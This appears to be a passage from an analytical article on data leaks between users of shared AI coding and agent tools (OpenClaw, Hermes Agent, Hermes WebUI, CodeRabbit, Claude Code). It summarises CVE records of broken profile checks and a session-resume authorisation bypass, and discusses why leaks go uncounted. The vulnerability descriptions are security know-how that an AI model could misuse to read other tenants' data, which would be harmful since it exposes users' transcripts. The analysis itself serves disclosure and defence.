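The cases in the last row and the two above it can cause the same loss. Suppose A and B, from competing clients, share a gateway. If the operator has restricted each session to its own history and a bug lets B's agent see something of A's anyway, the leak is a vulnerability because the software didn't do what the operator told it to do. If the operator has left the default in place, B's agent can read A's transcript as designed, so the leak isn't a vulnerability.

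In February, the GitHub Advisory Database still listed the behaviour in the last row as a flaw, though "primarily" one of configuration. OpenClaw's audit now reports the broad default as information only, or as a warning if the configuration also shows signs of more than one trust boundary.

OpenClaw describes the findings it rejects as common, but it lists only categories, not individual reports or totals. Readers therefore can't tell from the list how many researchers had found real installations with users who distrusted each other and how many had only imagined them.

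### Hermes Agent and a web interface for it

A separate maintainer develops Hermes WebUI, a web interface for Hermes Agent. The interface divides its data into profiles and is supposed to keep them apart. Before version 0.51.443, a logged-in user could retrieve a session transcript from another profile because the server didn't check the profile properly. NVD's *CVE-2026-55197 Detail* classifies this as broken access control.

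The same boundary failed in other places. NVD's *CVE-2026-49956* describes a session search that returned other profiles' data until version 0.51.269. *CVE-2026-58174*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes software that treated imported sessions with no recorded profile as belonging to the default profile. Users of that profile could then export the transcripts and read files from another profile's workspace. When each part of a program needs its own check, developers can easily forget one, which is a practical reason to give each tenant a separate instance.

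Hermes Agent itself had a flaw that sounds similar. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11461* (2026) reports that versions up to 0.12.0 could let someone bypass an authorisation check when resuming a session by its title. It adds that Nous Research was told early and didn't respond.

The two products offer different protections, which probably explains much of the difference in treatment. Hermes WebUI is supposed to stop one user from reading another profile's transcript. Nous Research trusts all permitted users of Hermes Agent equally, so one who resumed a colleague's session wouldn't have crossed a boundary the company recognises. If an outsider could have done it, the flaw would clearly fall within the company's policy. The INCIBE record doesn't specify which kind of user could exploit the flaw, and silence from Nous Research isn't evidence that the company considered the question and rejected the report.

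### What vulnerability reports leave uncounted

None of these reports measures how many installations serve people who distrust each other. The closest figure is CodeRabbit's 80,000 installations, but everyone knew that service was shared. For software that customers run themselves, an internet scan could count the gateways reachable from outside, but it would miss those behind a company firewall and couldn't show whether a gateway's users were colleagues or competitors. Researchers could instead ask operators how many people use each installation and whether all of them may see each other's work. The sample would need to include operators who had never thought about the question, and they are the least likely to answer.

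The number of failures is just as uncertain. Researchers found the flaws in Claude Code, CodeRabbit and Qodo by testing the products, not by investigating a customer's loss. Their reports show that one user could have harmed another, but not that anyone did. CodeRabbit put "No customer data was accessed" at the top of its response, but further down the company says only that its investigation found no evidence of access. How reassuring that is depends on what the company's logs record.

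The official record of the Claude Code flaw likewise lists no known exploitation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA made that assessment on 20 April 2026, about two months before Kalendarov and colleagues published the details, so it couldn't have covered exploitation by anyone who learned of the flaw from them.

Leaks between users are also easy to miss, since nothing stops working. If users notice 1 in 20 leaks, and 1 in 10 of those leads to a public report, each leak has a 0.5% chance of becoming public. The chance that 100 independent leaks produce no public report is then about 61% (0.995^100). These rates are invented, but they show why a lack of public cases is weak evidence that few leaks occur.

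Which cases get published also depends on where researchers happen to look. Amiet examined CodeRabbit because an audience member suggested it after a talk about Qodo. Four tools appear in one report because Kalendarov and colleagues at Cymulate, which sells simulations of such attacks, chose to test them together. Nous Research offers no bug bounty for Hermes Agent, so researchers have less reason to spend time on it.

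Severity scores aren't comparable across these cases either. The current scoring system has a field for whether an attack depends on particular conditions in the deployment. MITRE's record for Claude Code lists such a condition, because the computer must have several users. The February entry for OpenClaw's session tools lists none, although that flaw also matters only when people share an agent, and its score is higher, at 6.9. For the Hermes Agent flaw, INCIBE lists scores of 2.1, 6.3 and 6.5 under three versions of the scoring system.

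Counting vulnerabilities can even favor the product that separates users less. Hermes WebUI has at least three recorded vulnerabilities for failing to separate profiles. An OpenClaw gateway lets every agent read every transcript by default, but this doesn't count as a vulnerability because OpenClaw doesn't promise to prevent it. Two competing clients who chose the product with fewer recorded leaks between users could therefore get less separation.
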